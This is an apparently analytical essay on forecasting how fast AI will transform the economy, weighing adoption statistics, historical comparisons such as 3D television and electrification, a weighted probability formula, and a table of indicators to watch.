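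The evidence supports a narrower claim, that by the end of 2027 at least half of employed Americans aged 18 to 64 will say in the Real-Time Population Survey that they use generative AI for their jobs. The share was 45.2 percent in May 2026 and had risen by an average of 1.7 percentage points a quarter since August 2024. At that rate it would pass 50 percent in early 2027, so a probability of about 85 percent seems reasonable.

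Someone who wants to defend the stronger claim should define "transformed". One possible test is whether American output per hour grows by at least 5 percent a year for three years in a row before the end of 2031. Its growth has averaged a little over 2 percent a year since the Second World War. Output per hour doubles in 35 years at 2 percent growth and in 14 years at 5 percent. The best argument that growth will meet this test would be that AI will soon automate research and most office work, and ChatGPT's early growth is almost irrelevant to whether it will.

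### Auditing the claim that AI will fail

"AI has to be pushed on people, so it will go the way of 3D television."

This claim also fails to distinguish bundled AI from AI that people choose. Limiting it to bundled features would fix that, and it would then be partly true that companies push AI. The firm that He and colleagues studied is an example of an employer doing so. Even there, 113 of the 564 developers in the main analysis never used the tools, although some may have left before the tools arrived.

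The main flaw in dismissing predictions of rapid AI progress as hype is that the argument compares AI only with heavily promoted products that failed. Manufacturers abandoned 3D television in the 2010s, but smartphones were also heavily promoted, and they spread widely.

The number of adopters also gives the claim little support, because AI would have to lose most of its present users to follow 3D television. The low share of households that pay is better evidence, but the claim doesn't specify a date. Even if today's products failed, the history of video calling suggests that AI use could return in another form.

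A version of the claim that fits the evidence would be: "Many people counted as users of bundled AI features will seldom use them on purpose, and at the end of 2027 fewer than 15 percent of PNC's household customers will pay for a generative AI subscription." The share paying was about 2 percent in 2026, after growing by about 155 percent in a year. At that rate it would reach around 7 percent by the deadline, so the second part of the claim has perhaps a 90 percent chance of being right. Testing the first part would require companies to publish how often people open a feature deliberately, and few have any reason to do so.

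### When consumer products are the wrong comparison

Smartphones, Google+ and the Picturephone are useful comparisons for judging whether people will choose a chatbot, keep using it and pay for it, but not for judging how adopting AI changes a firm's output, because a household doesn't have to reorganise anything to watch a film on a video recorder. Electric motors and office computers are closer comparisons for firms adopting AI.

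The number of adopters hardly matters for AI that does AI research, because a handful of laboratories could change the technology even if the share of households using it stayed the same. Any reference class based on adoption is therefore wrong for this case. Earlier tools that sped up research would be a better comparison, but none of them could do research largely on their own.

*AI is not normal technology* goes further and questions whether AI belongs in the same category as electricity, because earlier technologies helped people think and AI imitates thinking. It also argues that reasoning from precedent, taken to its limit, would rule out any change larger than all the previous ones. That is a fair objection to treating electrification as proof. But a category with no past members provides no rate or delay to forecast from, so a forecaster who puts AI in its own category still needs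 other evidence.

One way is to weight the two views. Let *w* be the probability that AI will largely automate its own research and deployment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of transformation within ten years is 50 percent in that case and 5 percent otherwise. The overall chance is

0.50*w* + 0.05(1 − *w*).

The forecast is 9.5 percent if *w* is 10 percent and 27.5 percent if *w* is 50 percent. Two people who agree about the history of electricity can therefore reach very different forecasts, and more research on 1920s factories won't settle their disagreement.

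AI researchers' forecasts depend heavily on whether the question is about what machines can do or how they are used. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which language models mostly drafted and people checked, cites a survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. The estimate for full automation had been 48 years later in the previous survey, so neither that date nor the 69-year gap is reliable. Still, the researchers did not expect automation to follow directly from ability.

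### What to watch for

The fast and slow views both predict growth, so another hundred million ChatGPT users would do little to show which is right. Narayanan and Kapoor say the same about a single disappointing or impressive model. Sarma and colleagues suggest two better reasons to rethink long timelines: AI systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's 26 percent is about half of that second threshold, if "leading" research counts as substantially automating it.

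| What to measure | Would favour fast transformation | Would favour slow transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work hours with AI | Rises several times over within a few years | Stays at a few percent while the number of users grows |
| Software releases and use of new apps | Start to grow nearly as fast as code | Stay far behind code |
| Gains in old code and established firms | Catch up with gains in new ones | Remain small until the old systems are replaced |
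| Human review of AI's work | Firms drop it and faults don't increase | Faults force firms to restore it |
| AI-led research in laboratories | Outside evaluators confirm a large share, and progress speeds up | The share rises but progress doesn't speed up |
| Output per hour in the whole economy | Grows well above its usual rate for several years | Stays near its usual rate |

Laboratories could confirm faster research within months, but national productivity figures fluctuate so much that it may take years to distinguish a real acceleration from a good year or two. Forecasters who wait for the productivity figures will learn of a fast transformation late, but faster research does not necessarily mean a faster-growing economy. They should therefore decide in advance how much each result would change their estimate.
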